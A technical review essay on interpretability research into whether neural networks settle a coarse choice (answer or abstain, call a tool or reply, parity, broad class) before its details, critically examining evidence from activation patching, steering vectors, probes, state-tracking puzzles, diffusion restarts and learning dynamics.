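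The researchers also intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. The gate heads come before the router heads partly because the researchers searched for gate heads only in earlier layers.

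In their most informative test, the researchers started from a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the routers' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gates' token in only 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads in a run with an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads kept their outputs from an injected run.

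The gate heads thus influence whether a position appears in the answer, but have little effect on which one. This separates a coarse choice from its content more clearly than the probe studies do. It doesn't show that the routers depend on the gate heads, though, because the researchers supplied the router outputs from another run. To test that, they would need to reset the gate heads and check whether the routers still find the altered token by themselves. If they do, the network computes whether to include a position separately from which position to include, and combines the two results afterwards.

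### Answering before there is an answer

A model that is asked a factual question has to choose whether to answer and what to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a mechanism, proposed in 2025, in which the model declines to answer by default. Internal features that respond to familiar people, places and things suppress this default. In this account, the model makes something up when these features suppress the default but it lacks the knowledge to answer.

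Such a gate would let a model commit to answering before it has an answer, as in a commit-then-specify account, because a model can recognize a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. Suppose the training data often included a minor novelist's name but never her birthplace. If the name alone switches off the refusal, the model has to produce a town without having learned the correct one.

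Committing to an answer may not have a distinct internal state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* examined 32,768 features and found one that promotes the opening word of a refusal. It found no corresponding feature for wrong answers, which were associated mainly with topic and phrasing. "Committed to answering" might therefore just mean "not refusing". The features came from the base model, but the instruction-tuned version answered the questions, so the search could have missed relevant features.

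Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, timed the choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They collected tokens that open an admission of ignorance, such as the start of "Unsure", and compared them with the rest of the vocabulary at the last prompt token:

margin = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the abstention tokens

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. On questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the prompt, the margin was still positive 27% of the time.

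Because each block adds to the residual stream, Nguyen and colleagues could divide the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, even when the model eventually abstained. In the runs where it abstained, the contributions then turned sharply towards abstaining. They conclude that commitment builds up early and that a later correction is often too weak to overturn it.

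The early lean toward answering looks more like a default than a commitment, because it appears in both kinds of run and later layers reverse it whenever the model abstains. The known-entity account describes the opposite default, in which the model declines unless something suppresses the refusal. Both could be true, because the contributions include only what each component adds directly to the final margin. An early signal that works by changing later components would not show up until those components act.

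The components' names are also a little misleading. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components mostly made models abstain less often, contrary to what the name suggests, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 3.4% flipping the other way. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. They think these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them impairs that ability.

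The margin also doesn't fully separate the choice to answer from the answer. If a response opens with "Paris", that is the token with the highest logit outside the abstention set. Every component that raises this logit therefore counts as promoting commitment, though some of those components may be retrieving the answer.

Models clearly do answer questions without having a correct answer, but they may still have a wrong one before they commit. One of the three question sets, SQuAD 2.0, pairs passages with questions designed to look answerable when they aren't. A model might find a plausible date in the passage and answer because it found one, so the detail would come first and cause the choice. To distinguish this from a commitment without content, researchers would need to track both the margin and the wrong date through the layers. They would also need to use responses that open with a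 neutral word, so that the two don't share a token.

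## Evidence from editing hidden states

Researchers can edit hidden states to test how later layers use a coarse choice. Results from the most common edit, patching a token's whole hidden state, are easy to over-interpret.

### Replacing the whole state

In any network, copying the final token's whole state from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient) must switch the answer at some layer, as with the patches from sentiment prompts into exam questions. The answer switches once the donor's state contains enough information to outweigh what the remaining layers take from the recipient's prompt.

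The switch shows when information reaches the final token, but not whether later layers change the choice. Suppose the donor's state favours a plain reply at layer 15, and layer 20 changes this to a tool call using only what the state already contains. If a researcher copies the layer-15 state into the recipient, layer 20 makes the same change there, and the recipient calls a tool. The patch therefore reproduces the donor's final answer whether or not a later layer changed the choice.

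This limits what we can conclude from *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), a study of how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct distinguish consequence from contrast. The models filled a gap with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ____ to pass the exam." The answer becomes "able" when "so" replaces "yet". The researchers copied hidden states between the two versions.

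Patches at the conjunction's token flipped Llama's answer in the early to middle layers but not later. Patching a layer's output at the final token had little effect in the lower layers and flipped the answer at around layer 15 of 32. Both results fit a network that moves information from the conjunction to the final token at roughly that depth, after which editing the conjunction no longer changes the answer.

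Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the remaining layers mostly pass the decision on, and that swapping activations in the higher layers can't reverse it. If they swapped the whole residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds), the claim about reversal can't hold for the final token, because a swap after the last layer must reproduce the donor run's answer. If they swapped only what one layer adds, their result means that no single higher layer adds enough to change the answer, though several together still could.

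### Changing only the coarse choice

A better test changes the coarse choice at layer k and leaves later layers to work out the details. The sentences about ability could support a version of it, because the right answer depends on both the conjunction and the verb:

| First clause | "so" | "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ("studied hard") | able | unable |
| Unfavourable ("breaks rules") | unable | able |

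One test would copy the hidden state at layer k from a donor prompt, "studied hard, yet", into a recipient prompt, "breaks rules, so", both of which lead to "unable". If the copied state contains only the contrast, later layers should combine it with the recipient's unfavourable clause and change the answer to "able". If the state already contains the verdict, the answer should stay "unable". Repeating the test at every layer would show when a verdict replaces the contrast. Bhattacharyya and Wein paired prompts with opposite answers, so both possibilities predict the same flip in their experiment.

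In the Tokyo example, a researcher could add only a "call" direction at layer k. If this makes the model open a call, a probe for the tool at the same token has four main possible results:

| Reading in the later layers | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| get_weather becomes readable only with the edit | The choice of tool depends on the call state |
| get_weather is equally readable without the edit | The network computes the tool separately |
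| A tool from the runs used to build the direction becomes readable | The edit specified more than the coarse choice |
| No tool is readable | The model may choose the tool after writing the marker |

### The tool-call vector

Gong and colleagues came close to this test because they edited a single direction, the tool-call vector, instead of a whole state. They also measured when several related signals appear at the final prompt token of Qwen3-8B. Their prompts contained either an execution verb such as "write" or an analysis verb such as "discuss".

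| Layer | What they found |
|---|---|
| 1 | A probe separates the two kinds of request with an AUC above 0.9 |
| 20–23 | The difference between them along the tool-call vector rises sharply |
| 24 | Adding or subtracting the vector switches every decision |
| 27 | Under the logit lens, the call marker's logit first differs by more than 1 |
| 33–35 | Feed-forward blocks differ most in what they add directly to the marker's logit |

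The reading at layer 1 probably reflects only the verb. The two kinds of request barely differ along the tool-call vector in the first 15 layers.

The estimate of layer 27 depends on the threshold. The lens difference ends at about 7.1, passing 10% of that value at layer 25 and half at layer 29. The estimate from editing is also less sharp than it looks, because control over the decision seems to build up across about three layers. Gong and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each of four layers. Adding the vector at layer 22 made 82% of analysis prompts open a call, and after subtracting it there, 45.7% of execution prompts still opened one. The figures were 100% and 12% at layer 23, and 100% and 0% from layer 24.

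Another experiment tests the vector's effect separately from that of the rest of the state. The researchers swapped the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 between paired runs, which moved each layer-24 state about three quarters of the way along the vector towards its counterpart in the other run. The model then opened a call on 95% of analysis prompts, up from 3%, and still did so on 93% of execution prompts. When the researchers restored each state's original position along the vector but left the rest of the state swapped, the rate fell to 0% for analysis prompts and rose to 100% for execution prompts.

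The imbalance in the swap fits their view that calling the tool is the default on these tasks. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of a call was 0.85, compared with 0.004 for analysis verbs. The default comes mainly from the instructions on how to format a call. Without them, the probability fell almost to zero, even when the prompt still described the tool.

The layer-24 edits are good evidence that the decision persists in these clear-cut cases. The twelve remaining layers could attend to the original verb again, but they did not restore the original decision. The result is weaker in realistic conversations. When Gong and colleagues applied the same vector in customer-service dialogues thousands of tokens long, adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. The vector may have been too small for these prompts,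 or other parts of the state may have supported the call.

Gong and colleagues scored only the first token of the response, so we don't know whether the tool and its arguments follow the edit. The coding prompts also offered only one tool, write_file, so the model had no choice of tool. After the researchers adjusted the vector's length, it also made the model start calls in tests with web search, database and email tools. The vector therefore doesn't just mean "write a file", which is what we would expect of a coarse call state. The customer-service dialogues offered between 16 and 43 tools, so a natural next step would have been to record which tool the model named after the edit, though the model could still have chosen it after writing the marker.

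One of their experiments suggests that information about the tool contributes to the coarse choice. They crossed two verbs with two tools and counted how often the model opened a call:

| Verb in the request | write_file available | submit_review available |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

The word "review" nearly always leads to a call or nearly always to a plain reply, depending on the available tool. The network must therefore compare the request with the tool before it decides whether to call. If several tools were available, this comparison might also identify which one fits, so some of the detail would come before the commitment. However, "write" led the model to start a call in 34% of cases where the only tool was for submitting reviews. The model seems to have committed to these calls without a suitable tool, which fits a commit-then-specify account better.

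The timings also differ between models. In Qwen3-8B the edit works before the lens difference passes 1, but in five of the seven models the difference passes this threshold 8 to 19 layers before the layer that Gong and colleagues edited. In the two Qwen3.5 models they edited the input to the last of 32 layers. Only that layer could still reverse the decision, so a successful edit there is very weak evidence that the decision persists.

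### A commitment that no layer corrects

Jacopin makes a stronger claim about persistence, that no later layer corrects an early commitment even when it is wrong. In his main experiment, Gemma 2 2B completes a four-line verse. The third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops just before its last word. He used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained model that breaks the feed-forward computation into many features, each of which can write to several later layers. At one token position at a time, he suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around". When he did this at the final token, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. When he did it at any other position, the probability stayed near its starting value.

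The spike is weak evidence of early planning because it occurs at the final token, where the model predicts the rhyming word itself. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku placed the planning at the line break before the rhyming line, which gives the model a whole line to write towards the planned word. In his July 2026 revision, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in his models.

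The injected feature was also likely to work at the final token. He identified such features by how closely their output directions match the embeddings of particular words, so adding one near the end of the network pushes the prediction almost directly towards its word. Even so, the probability reached 0.1 in only 9 of the 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme group in this test.

Researchers could use rhyme to test dependence by injecting only the sound "-ound". A model that commits and then specifies should then choose "found", "ground" or "around" to fit the line. Jacopin tracked the probability of one word chosen in advance, so his results don't show whether later layers pick a word to suit an injected sound.

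He argues that certain attention heads sustain the choice, mainly one in layer 21. During the intervention, that head's attention to the edited position fell from 0.316 to 0.270, while the attention of a head in layer 20 rose from 0.107 to 0.134. But he injected the "around" feature from layer 22 onwards, so it could not affect layers 20 and 21 in the same forward pass. The shifts must come mainly from suppressing the "-out" feature at layer 16. He also reports a much smaller shift in the layer-21 head with injection alone, which injection from layer 22 onwards does not explain. He measured only one prompt and did not disable the heads to test whether the model still produces the rhyme without them.

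Jacopin tested irreversibility by adding a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength of the "around" feature. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and "back" stayed near zero. Layer 21 runs before the edited layers, so the edit couldn't have changed the attention of the layer-21 head, though Jacopin takes the lack of change as a sign that the commitment was locked. The failure of "back" is more relevant, but he didn't test "back" in the same layers with "around" absent, so it may have failed because three layers are too few for that feature to work.

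He also skipped groups of layers in Gemma while it wrote ten couplets:

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin concludes that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment. The drop from two rhymes to none could easily be chance. The contrast between the last two rows suggests that layers 22 and 23 matter, unless skipping four layers in a row simply damages the text. If they matter, the rhyme isn't secure until about 85% of the way through the network.

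The last row is also evidence against persistence. Eight couplets rhymed without the last two layers and only two with them, so those layers prevented a rhyme in at least six cases.

Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, rhymes less reliably. Under the logit lens, rhyming words appear in layers 11 to 14 and disappear in the last layer. Jacopin concludes that Llama searches for a rhyme but doesn't commit, and suggests that commitment may need more than 16 layers. As he acknowledges, the two models also differ in size, training data, tokenizer and attention design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. The definition of commitment is also a problem. If a choice that later layers discard doesn't count as a commitment, then by definition later layers never discard a commitment.

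His second task, factual recall in Llama, has the same problem as the patches at the conjunction. He replaced the hidden states of the subject, such as the name of a car, with those of another subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions in layers 0 to 3, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 in layers 12 to 15. He infers that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12. But the information about the subject may already have moved to the final token by then, and editing that token's hidden state might still change the answer.

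### Information that is readable but not used

Edits can also show that a signal is clearest in layers where changing it has little effect. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) studied how models represent quantities. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances between hidden states for different numbers followed a logarithmic scale most closely in the later layers. To test whether the model uses this structure, Cacioli trained a regression to predict a number's logarithm from hidden states, then moved the states along the resulting direction. The task was to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

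At layer 5, the edit changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic structure was strongest, the edit had only 1.22 times the effect of random directions. A researcher who assumed that the comparison happens where the structure is clearest would therefore place it about 18 layers after a point where the information had already been shown to affect the answer.

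The contrast is less clear in Mistral, where the edit had 2.85 times the effect of random directions at layer 13 and 2.29 times at layer 22. Cacioli also gives two values for the average effect at Llama's layer 23, 0.001 and 0.011, and only the larger fits the reported ratio. The layer comparison was exploratory and followed a failed preregistered test, in which the models compared written digits so accurately that the edits had little room to change their answers.

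Finding the right direction is also difficult. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, the regression fitted perfectly at every layer, but many other directions would have fitted perfectly too. The direction found at layer 23 may not be the one that later layers use. Or the model may have used the magnitude to make the comparison before layer 23.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that grammatical information can be readable from a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't use it to answer. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. The paper compared models' answers on 48 such items in English, Chinese and German with the best logit-lens reading and the best probe. On items of the "promised" kind, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered correctly 25% of the time, while the best lens reading was right 66.7%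 of the time and the best probe 90.3%. Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for 58.3% of these items, although a probe identified the right person every time.

The model's hidden states thus contain a correct assignment that often doesn't determine its answer. The probes read from the names and the verb, so some of the information they find may never reach the token where the model answers. Choosing the best probe from many layers and token combinations also favours the probes.

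Lu and colleagues report what they call preliminary causal evidence, from activation patching, that instruction tuning shifts the layer at which the model's output matrix can decode the information. After tuning, that layer comes about ten layers after the one at which the probe can decode it. This gap is between two ways of reading the hidden states, so it does not show that the model uses the information ten layers after it becomes available.

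### When later layers compensate

Later layers can partly undo an edit, which makes both failed and successful tests harder to interpret. Suppose an edit lowers the call marker's logit by a, and later layers respond by raising it by b:

observed change = −a + b

If b is close to a, the edited component looks unimportant even though the unedited network relies on it. Later layers can respond this way because attention retrieves information from the prompt again, or because other components change their output when one fails. The final rescaling step can have a similar effect. It divides the state by a measure of its size, so an edit that makes the state larger shrinks everything else in it.

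In a factual recall experiment, Jacopin edited a hidden state by adding the difference between the states for France and Germany, which can change the answer from Paris to Berlin. When the added difference was shorter than about 1.2 times the natural distance between the two states, the next one or two layers absorbed most of it. If a weak edit fails to change the answer, that is therefore poor evidence that the network has committed to it.

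Gong and colleagues found a mismatch between two measurements of several attention heads, which compensation could explain. They first measured how much more each head adds directly to the call marker's logit on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. They then replaced the head's output on analysis prompts with its output on execution prompts and measured how much the logit changed.

| Attention head | Difference in direct contribution | Change after replacement |
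|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, head 6 | 0.06 | 1.28 |
| Layer 29, head 9 | 4.15 | 1.34 |
| Layer 33, head 29 | 7.91 | 0.62 |
| Layer 33, head 11 | 3.32 | −0.39 |

If nothing after a head responded to the replacement, the two columns should roughly match. Head 6 in layer 25 works mostly through later components. The two heads in layer 33 show the opposite pattern. Almost none of their extra contribution remains in the output, although only a few blocks come after them. Those blocks may cancel it, or the two measures may treat the final rescaling differently. Gong and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a difference in the heads' roles and do not test whether later blocks compensate.

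Damage can also have little effect because several components already carried the same signal. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, the researchers found 18 components whose outputs restored the full preference for a call when copied into an analysis run. Reversing those components in an execution run removed only about 60% of the preference, and reversing a similar set in Qwen3-14B removed about 41%. In both models, random sets of the same size restored almost as much, so no small set seems to carry the decision alone.

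Later layers can also compensate for an erasure, which weakens it as a test of dependence. If get_weather still forms after a researcher erases the "call" state at layer 14, layer 16 may have rebuilt that state from the prompt, and the choice of tool may still depend on it. The researcher needs to check the later layers for the "call" state after the edit. If it has returned, one option is to hold it at the erased value in every later layer.

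A coarse choice might stay the same from layer 14 to the end because later layers leave it alone, or because they keep recomputing it from the prompt and get the same result. These two cases look identical until someone edits the choice. If the original choice then returns, later layers can overwrite the edited state, so the choice's stability in the unedited run was not due to an irreversible commitment.

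Stronger edits can overcome compensation, but they may also change the output by disrupting the network. Gong and colleagues compared their tool-call vector with random vectors of the same length. Adding a random vector at layer 24 led the model to open a tool call on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with at most 0.3% at the neighbouring layers they tested. On requests without action verbs, subtracting the tool-call vector at 1.5 times its normal strength stopped every call in Qwen3.5-9B, but a random vector of that length stopped 73.8% of them, so much of the effect at that strength could be disruption. Repeating an edit at several strengths, with a random control at each, would help separate its specific effect from general disruption.

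## Evidence from models whose coarse and fine answers are known in advance

In most studies of language models, researchers have to infer the coarse and fine labels from a prompt's wording or from what the model does next. A puzzle with one correct answer lets them calculate both labels exactly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Some of the models worked out a binary property of the answer in early layers and the rest of the answer in later layers, while others reached the answer without that first step.

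### Three objects in a row

Three objects A, B and C can be arranged in a row in six ways. The model reads a list of rearrangements and must output the current arrangement after each one. Every rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the current arrangement is the coarse label, and the exact arrangement is the fine label.

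Suppose the list is (12), (23), (12), where (12) means swapping the objects in the first and second places. The row changes from ABC to BAC, then to BCA, then to CBA. An odd number of swaps can produce three of the six arrangements: BAC, ACB and CBA. The single swap (13) would also produce CBA. Picking one of six equally likely arrangements takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Parity provides 1 bit, and the choice among the remaining three arrangements provides the other 1.58.

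A network can find the parity by counting the odd rearrangements in any order, but the exact arrangement depends on the order in which the rearrangements are applied. Starting from ABC, for example, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. A network would therefore plausibly need fewer layers to find the parity than to find the exact arrangement.

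Parity is also hard to predict from surface wording, unlike labels such as "pain" and "pleasure". Each odd rearrangement in a list flips it, so on a long list, a classifier that adds up weighted word counts would do little better than guessing.

### Two solutions to the same puzzle

Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements, with versions for three and five objects, and trained several language models on them. Most of their detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model with 12 layers. The trained models fell into two groups.

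Pairwise models combine neighbouring rearrangements. Each position in the list holds the combined effect of two rearrangements after one layer, four after two layers, and eight after three, so a list of 100 takes seven layers. Parity-first models use a similar doubling scheme for most of the answer but compute the parity of the whole list separately in a few early layers. Li and colleagues call these solutions the associative algorithm and the parity-associative algorithm.

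| Test | Parity-first models | Pairwise models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Succeeds from an early layer | Fails at every layer, or succeeds only at the last |
| Linear probe for the arrangement | Handles longer lists at deeper layers | Handles longer lists at deeper layers |
| Patching between lists of opposite parity | In the middle layers, restores part of the answer but not its parity | Restores parity and arrangement together |
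| Attention heads in early layers | Some attend mainly to odd rearrangements | No such heads |

At about layer 2 of the parity-first models, a probe for the arrangement gives the correct one a probability of about 1/3, as expected if only the parity is known. These models pass the chain-rule test for order because that layer contains the full bit of information about parity and almost none about which of the three arrangements with that parity is correct. A network without stages that gave the correct arrangement a probability of 1/3 would give the correct parity a probability of only 0.6.

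In the late layers of pairwise models, a linear probe can recover the arrangement but often not its parity, even though the arrangement determines the parity. No flat boundary separates the three odd arrangements from the three even ones, as with the paired corners of the square in the earlier example.

The patching results make it unlikely that pairwise models compute parity early in a form that a linear probe can't read. Li and colleagues paired each original list with an altered one that differed only in the first rearrangement, then ran the model on the altered list. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states from the start of the list up to a chosen position with those from the original list. In pairwise models, the results followed the same pattern whether or not the two lists had the same parity.

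In parity-first models, replacing the states at an early layer with those from the original list restored the original parity. When the states were replaced after the layers that compute parity (roughly layers 3 to 5), the answer kept the altered list's parity, even if the patch restored other information about the original arrangement. The last token already had the altered list's parity, and later layers did not recompute it from the restored states. This is good evidence that these models compute parity first and then keep it while computing the rest of the answer.

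The probe places the parity computation slightly earlier than the patching does. Both results can be right, because a probe succeeds as soon as parity is readable, while a patch can still change the parity until information about it stops moving from earlier positions to the last token.

The attention patterns fit this account. In a parity-first model trained on three objects, one head in layer 1 attended significantly more to odd rearrangements at 90.1% of the list lengths tested. In the comparable pairwise model, no head did so at more than 3.3% of lengths. Li and colleagues caution that their tests show what each algorithm would produce, and that a trained model may not follow either one exactly.

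Transformers can therefore learn to compute a binary label first, but other models learn the same task without a separate parity step.

### Whether the arrangement depends on the parity

A little algebra shows how the exact arrangement could depend on parity. Give each arrangement an index of 0, 1 or 2 in addition to its parity:

| Index | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABC | BAC |
| 1 | CAB | ACB |
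| 2 | BCA | CBA |

A rearrangement has the same index and parity as the row it produces from ABC, so (12) has index 0, (23) has index 1 and (13) has index 2, and all three are odd. The index then changes as follows, counting in a cycle of three so that −1 becomes 2:

new index = old index + index of the rearrangement, if the current parity is even

new index = old index − index of the rearrangement, if the current parity is odd

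In the worked example, (12) gives index 0 and odd parity. Because the parity is odd, the model has to subtract the index of (23), which gives 0 − 1 = 2 (mod 3) and even parity. The last swap adds 0 and makes the parity odd again. Index 2 with odd parity is CBA, the correct result. A network that ignored parity and always added would end with index 1, which is ACB.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), a study of which sequences a family of simple recurrent networks can track, describes a machine with a two-state part that tracks parity and a three-state part that turns one way or the other depending on the first part's state. The machine clearly computes a detail from a binary state, but it is a theoretical construction, so it shows only that such a computation is possible.

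Commit-then-specify requires the coarse answer itself to contribute to the fine one. In the formula, the index depends on the parity before each rearrangement, so the final index doesn't depend on the final parity. The patched parity-first models combined the altered list's parity with other information from the original list, so the two parts of the final answer can vary separately. It is still unknown whether these models use earlier parities to compute the rest, as the formula does. Li and colleagues leave that part of their algorithm vague and suspect that the networks partly rely on memorized cases.

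The geometry of the hidden states also suggests two separate parts. Near the last layer of parity-first models trained on three objects, the six arrangements sit at the corners of a triangular prism, with the odd arrangements on one triangular face and the even ones on the other. The edges between the faces pair each odd arrangement with an even one. These pairings differed between models, and the rows of the table above show one possibility.

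A follow-up, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), uses a puzzle in which a network tracks three numbers, x, y and z, over a series of a and b steps. The number x counts the a steps, y counts the b steps, and each b step adds the current value of x to z, so z depends on the order of the steps. Four a steps followed by four b steps give (4, 4, 16), while the reverse order gives (4, 4, 0). Three four-layer transformers got all three numbers right about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100. Small transformers can therefore learn a detail that depends on a running coarse count, although accuracy alone doesn't show which layers compute each number.

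### Which solution a model learns

Changing only the order of the training data could change which solution a model learned. Li and colleagues also compared architectures, sizes and starting points, with up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the pairwise and parity-first solutions. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise one if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-first one if they started from scratch. Model size made little difference.

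The researchers could also change which solution a model learned by first training it on another task. Even pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity-first solution after first learning to output only the parity. New models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the pairwise solution. Training first on random sequences did not change the proportion of models that learned each solution.

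Models that computed parity first did not perform better than pairwise models, which usually learned faster and coped better with lists longer than those in training. Parity-first models were still at least 98% accurate on parity at list lengths where they no longer were on the exact arrangement, so the coarse answer remained reliable after the details failed. If data order can determine whether a network computes a binary label first, a finding about tool calls in one trained assistant may not hold for another with the same architecture.

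### An image classifier trained to sort broadly first

In *HCL-FF*, Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) built a 17-layer image classifier whose early layers sort images into broad groups and later layers sort them into narrower ones. They used the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately instead of sending error signals back through the whole network. Each layer has a set of channels for every class, and the average activity of those channels is the layer's score for that class, called goodness.

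The researchers grouped similar classes into a tree. They trained the first layers to give the correct broad group the highest average goodness, and later layers to do the same for narrower groups. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, layers 0 to 4 separated the broadest groups well but had limited success with individual classes. Commit-then-specify predicts this order, but here the researchers imposed it through the training labels.

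Two earlier methods, CwComp and DeeperForward, train every layer on all the individual classes. Their early layers identified the exact class more accurately than those of HCL-FF, but the broad group less accurately. The scoring may partly explain the lower accuracy on broad groups. If Yao and colleagues scored these methods by group averages too, a layer could get the exact class right and the broad group wrong. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, a layer's goodness is 5 for cat, 1 for dog, 4 for car and 4 for truck. Cat has the highest goodness, but the average is 3 for the animals and 4 for the vehicles.

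It is also doubtful that HCL-FF's later layers use the early verdicts. Each layer normalizes its output before passing it on, specifically to remove the goodness scores. Later layers may still receive information about the broad group in another form, but not the measured scores. A second training objective pushes every layer's normalized output to separate the exact classes, so the early layers may already pass on details that their goodness scores don't show.

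The benefit of sorting broadly first depended on the number of classes. Without the second objective, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 54.65% to 61.61%, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 88.80% to 88.20%. In the full system, CIFAR-100 accuracy was lower when the researchers left the finest labels to the last few layers (68.40%) than when they spread the levels of detail evenly over the layers (70.76%).

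### Restarting a half-finished image

An image generator has no correct answer for a given run, but researchers can restart it from a half-finished image and count how often each outcome occurs. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) applied this method to a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The noise level falls as the image forms, so a choice settled at a higher noise level is settled earlier.

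Khilar generated 320 images and paused each at 12 noise levels. From every paused image, Khilar restarted generation 12 times with fresh random noise, for a total of 46,080 restarts, and labeled the results with a separate classifier. Khilar counted an image as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts gave the original outcome at that level and at every lower one. The median noise level at which images settled was 2.4 for vehicle or animal and 1.1 for the exact class.

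Because the exact class is nested within the broad one, it can never settle first. If 11 restarts produce a horse, then at least 11 produce an animal. The order is therefore guaranteed, and only the size of the gap between the two is informative.

Comparing pairs of classes avoids the problem, because every question then has two possible answers. For images that end as a cat or a deer, for example, Khilar took the restarts that produced either animal and calculated the share that produced a different animal from the original image. A pair counts as settled once this share stays below a threshold. The table gives the median noise level for each kind of pair.

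| Threshold | One vehicle, one animal | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

In CIFAR-10, the choice between a vehicle and an animal settles at 1.8 to 2.5 times the noise level of the choice between two animals, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times that of the choice between two vehicles. The gap for vehicles is less than one step on the study's noise scale, so the coarse-first pattern comes mainly from the comparison with choices between animals.

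Khilar also tried a measure that takes less compute because it needs no restarts. A classifier scores many noisy images on how much they look like a cat rather than a dog. At high noise, the scores form a single hump, and at lower noise they split into two. Ranking pairs of classes by the noise level at which the scores split gives a similar order to the restarts, with a rank correlation between 0.73 and 0.88.

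However, the timing of the split depends on the scale of the scores. Squeezing the extreme scores closer together keeps the images in the same order but packs more of them into the two ends of the scale, so one hump can become two. Switching to such a scale moved the splits by a median factor of 4.5. On the original scale, the vehicle–animal splits came at 5.8 times the noise level of the animal–animal splits, which greatly exaggerates the gap found with restarts. The restart results don't depend on the scale because they are based only on counts of outcomes.

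As in the other diffusion studies, neither measure reveals an order across layers. The timing may also have little to do with how the network is built. As Khilar explains, a perfect generator's chance of ending in a given class equals the probability of that class given the noisy image, under the training data. Two perfect generators trained on the same data would therefore settle each choice at the same noise levels, however different their layers were. A simple model based only on each class's average image and how pixels vary together within the class also predicted the splits with a correlation of 0.89.

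### Broad distinctions learned first

For some very simple networks, researchers can prove that training produces broad distinctions before narrow ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that learn the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. Their deep linear network multiplies its input x by two matrices of weights, with one hidden layer between them:

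prediction = W₂W₁x

The researchers split the relation between items and properties into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant or bird versus fish. Each has a singular value s, which measures how strong it is in the data. In hierarchical data, broad distinctions have larger singular values because they account for more of the differences between items. If every distinction starts with a tiny strength ε in the network, the time to learn one is about

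t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the speed of training. Take ε = 0.01, with s = 4 for animal versus plant and s = 2 for bird versus fish. The network learns the broad distinction after about 1.5τ and the narrow one after about 2.6τ. A shallow network, with a single matrix, lacks the division by s, so the times are 6.0τ and 5.3τ and the broad distinction has no head start.

The deep network can make temporary mistakes because it learns broad categories before finer ones. Partway through training, it has learned that a salmon is an animal but not how to separate fish from birds, so its prediction that a salmon can fly rises. The prediction falls again as it learns to tell the two apart.

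The network learns the distinctions with the largest singular values first. These aren't always the broad ones, because distinctions between narrow categories can have larger singular values if the categories differ sharply enough.

None of this implies an order across layers, because the network has only one hidden layer and, once trained, computes every distinction at once with the same two multiplications.

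The same limit applies to *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, the study of a transformer learning an artificial grammar. The model separated the broadest word categories first, the middle ones by training step 69,000, and the narrowest by step 134,000. It has only one layer, so it can't compute broad categories in one layer and narrow ones in the next.

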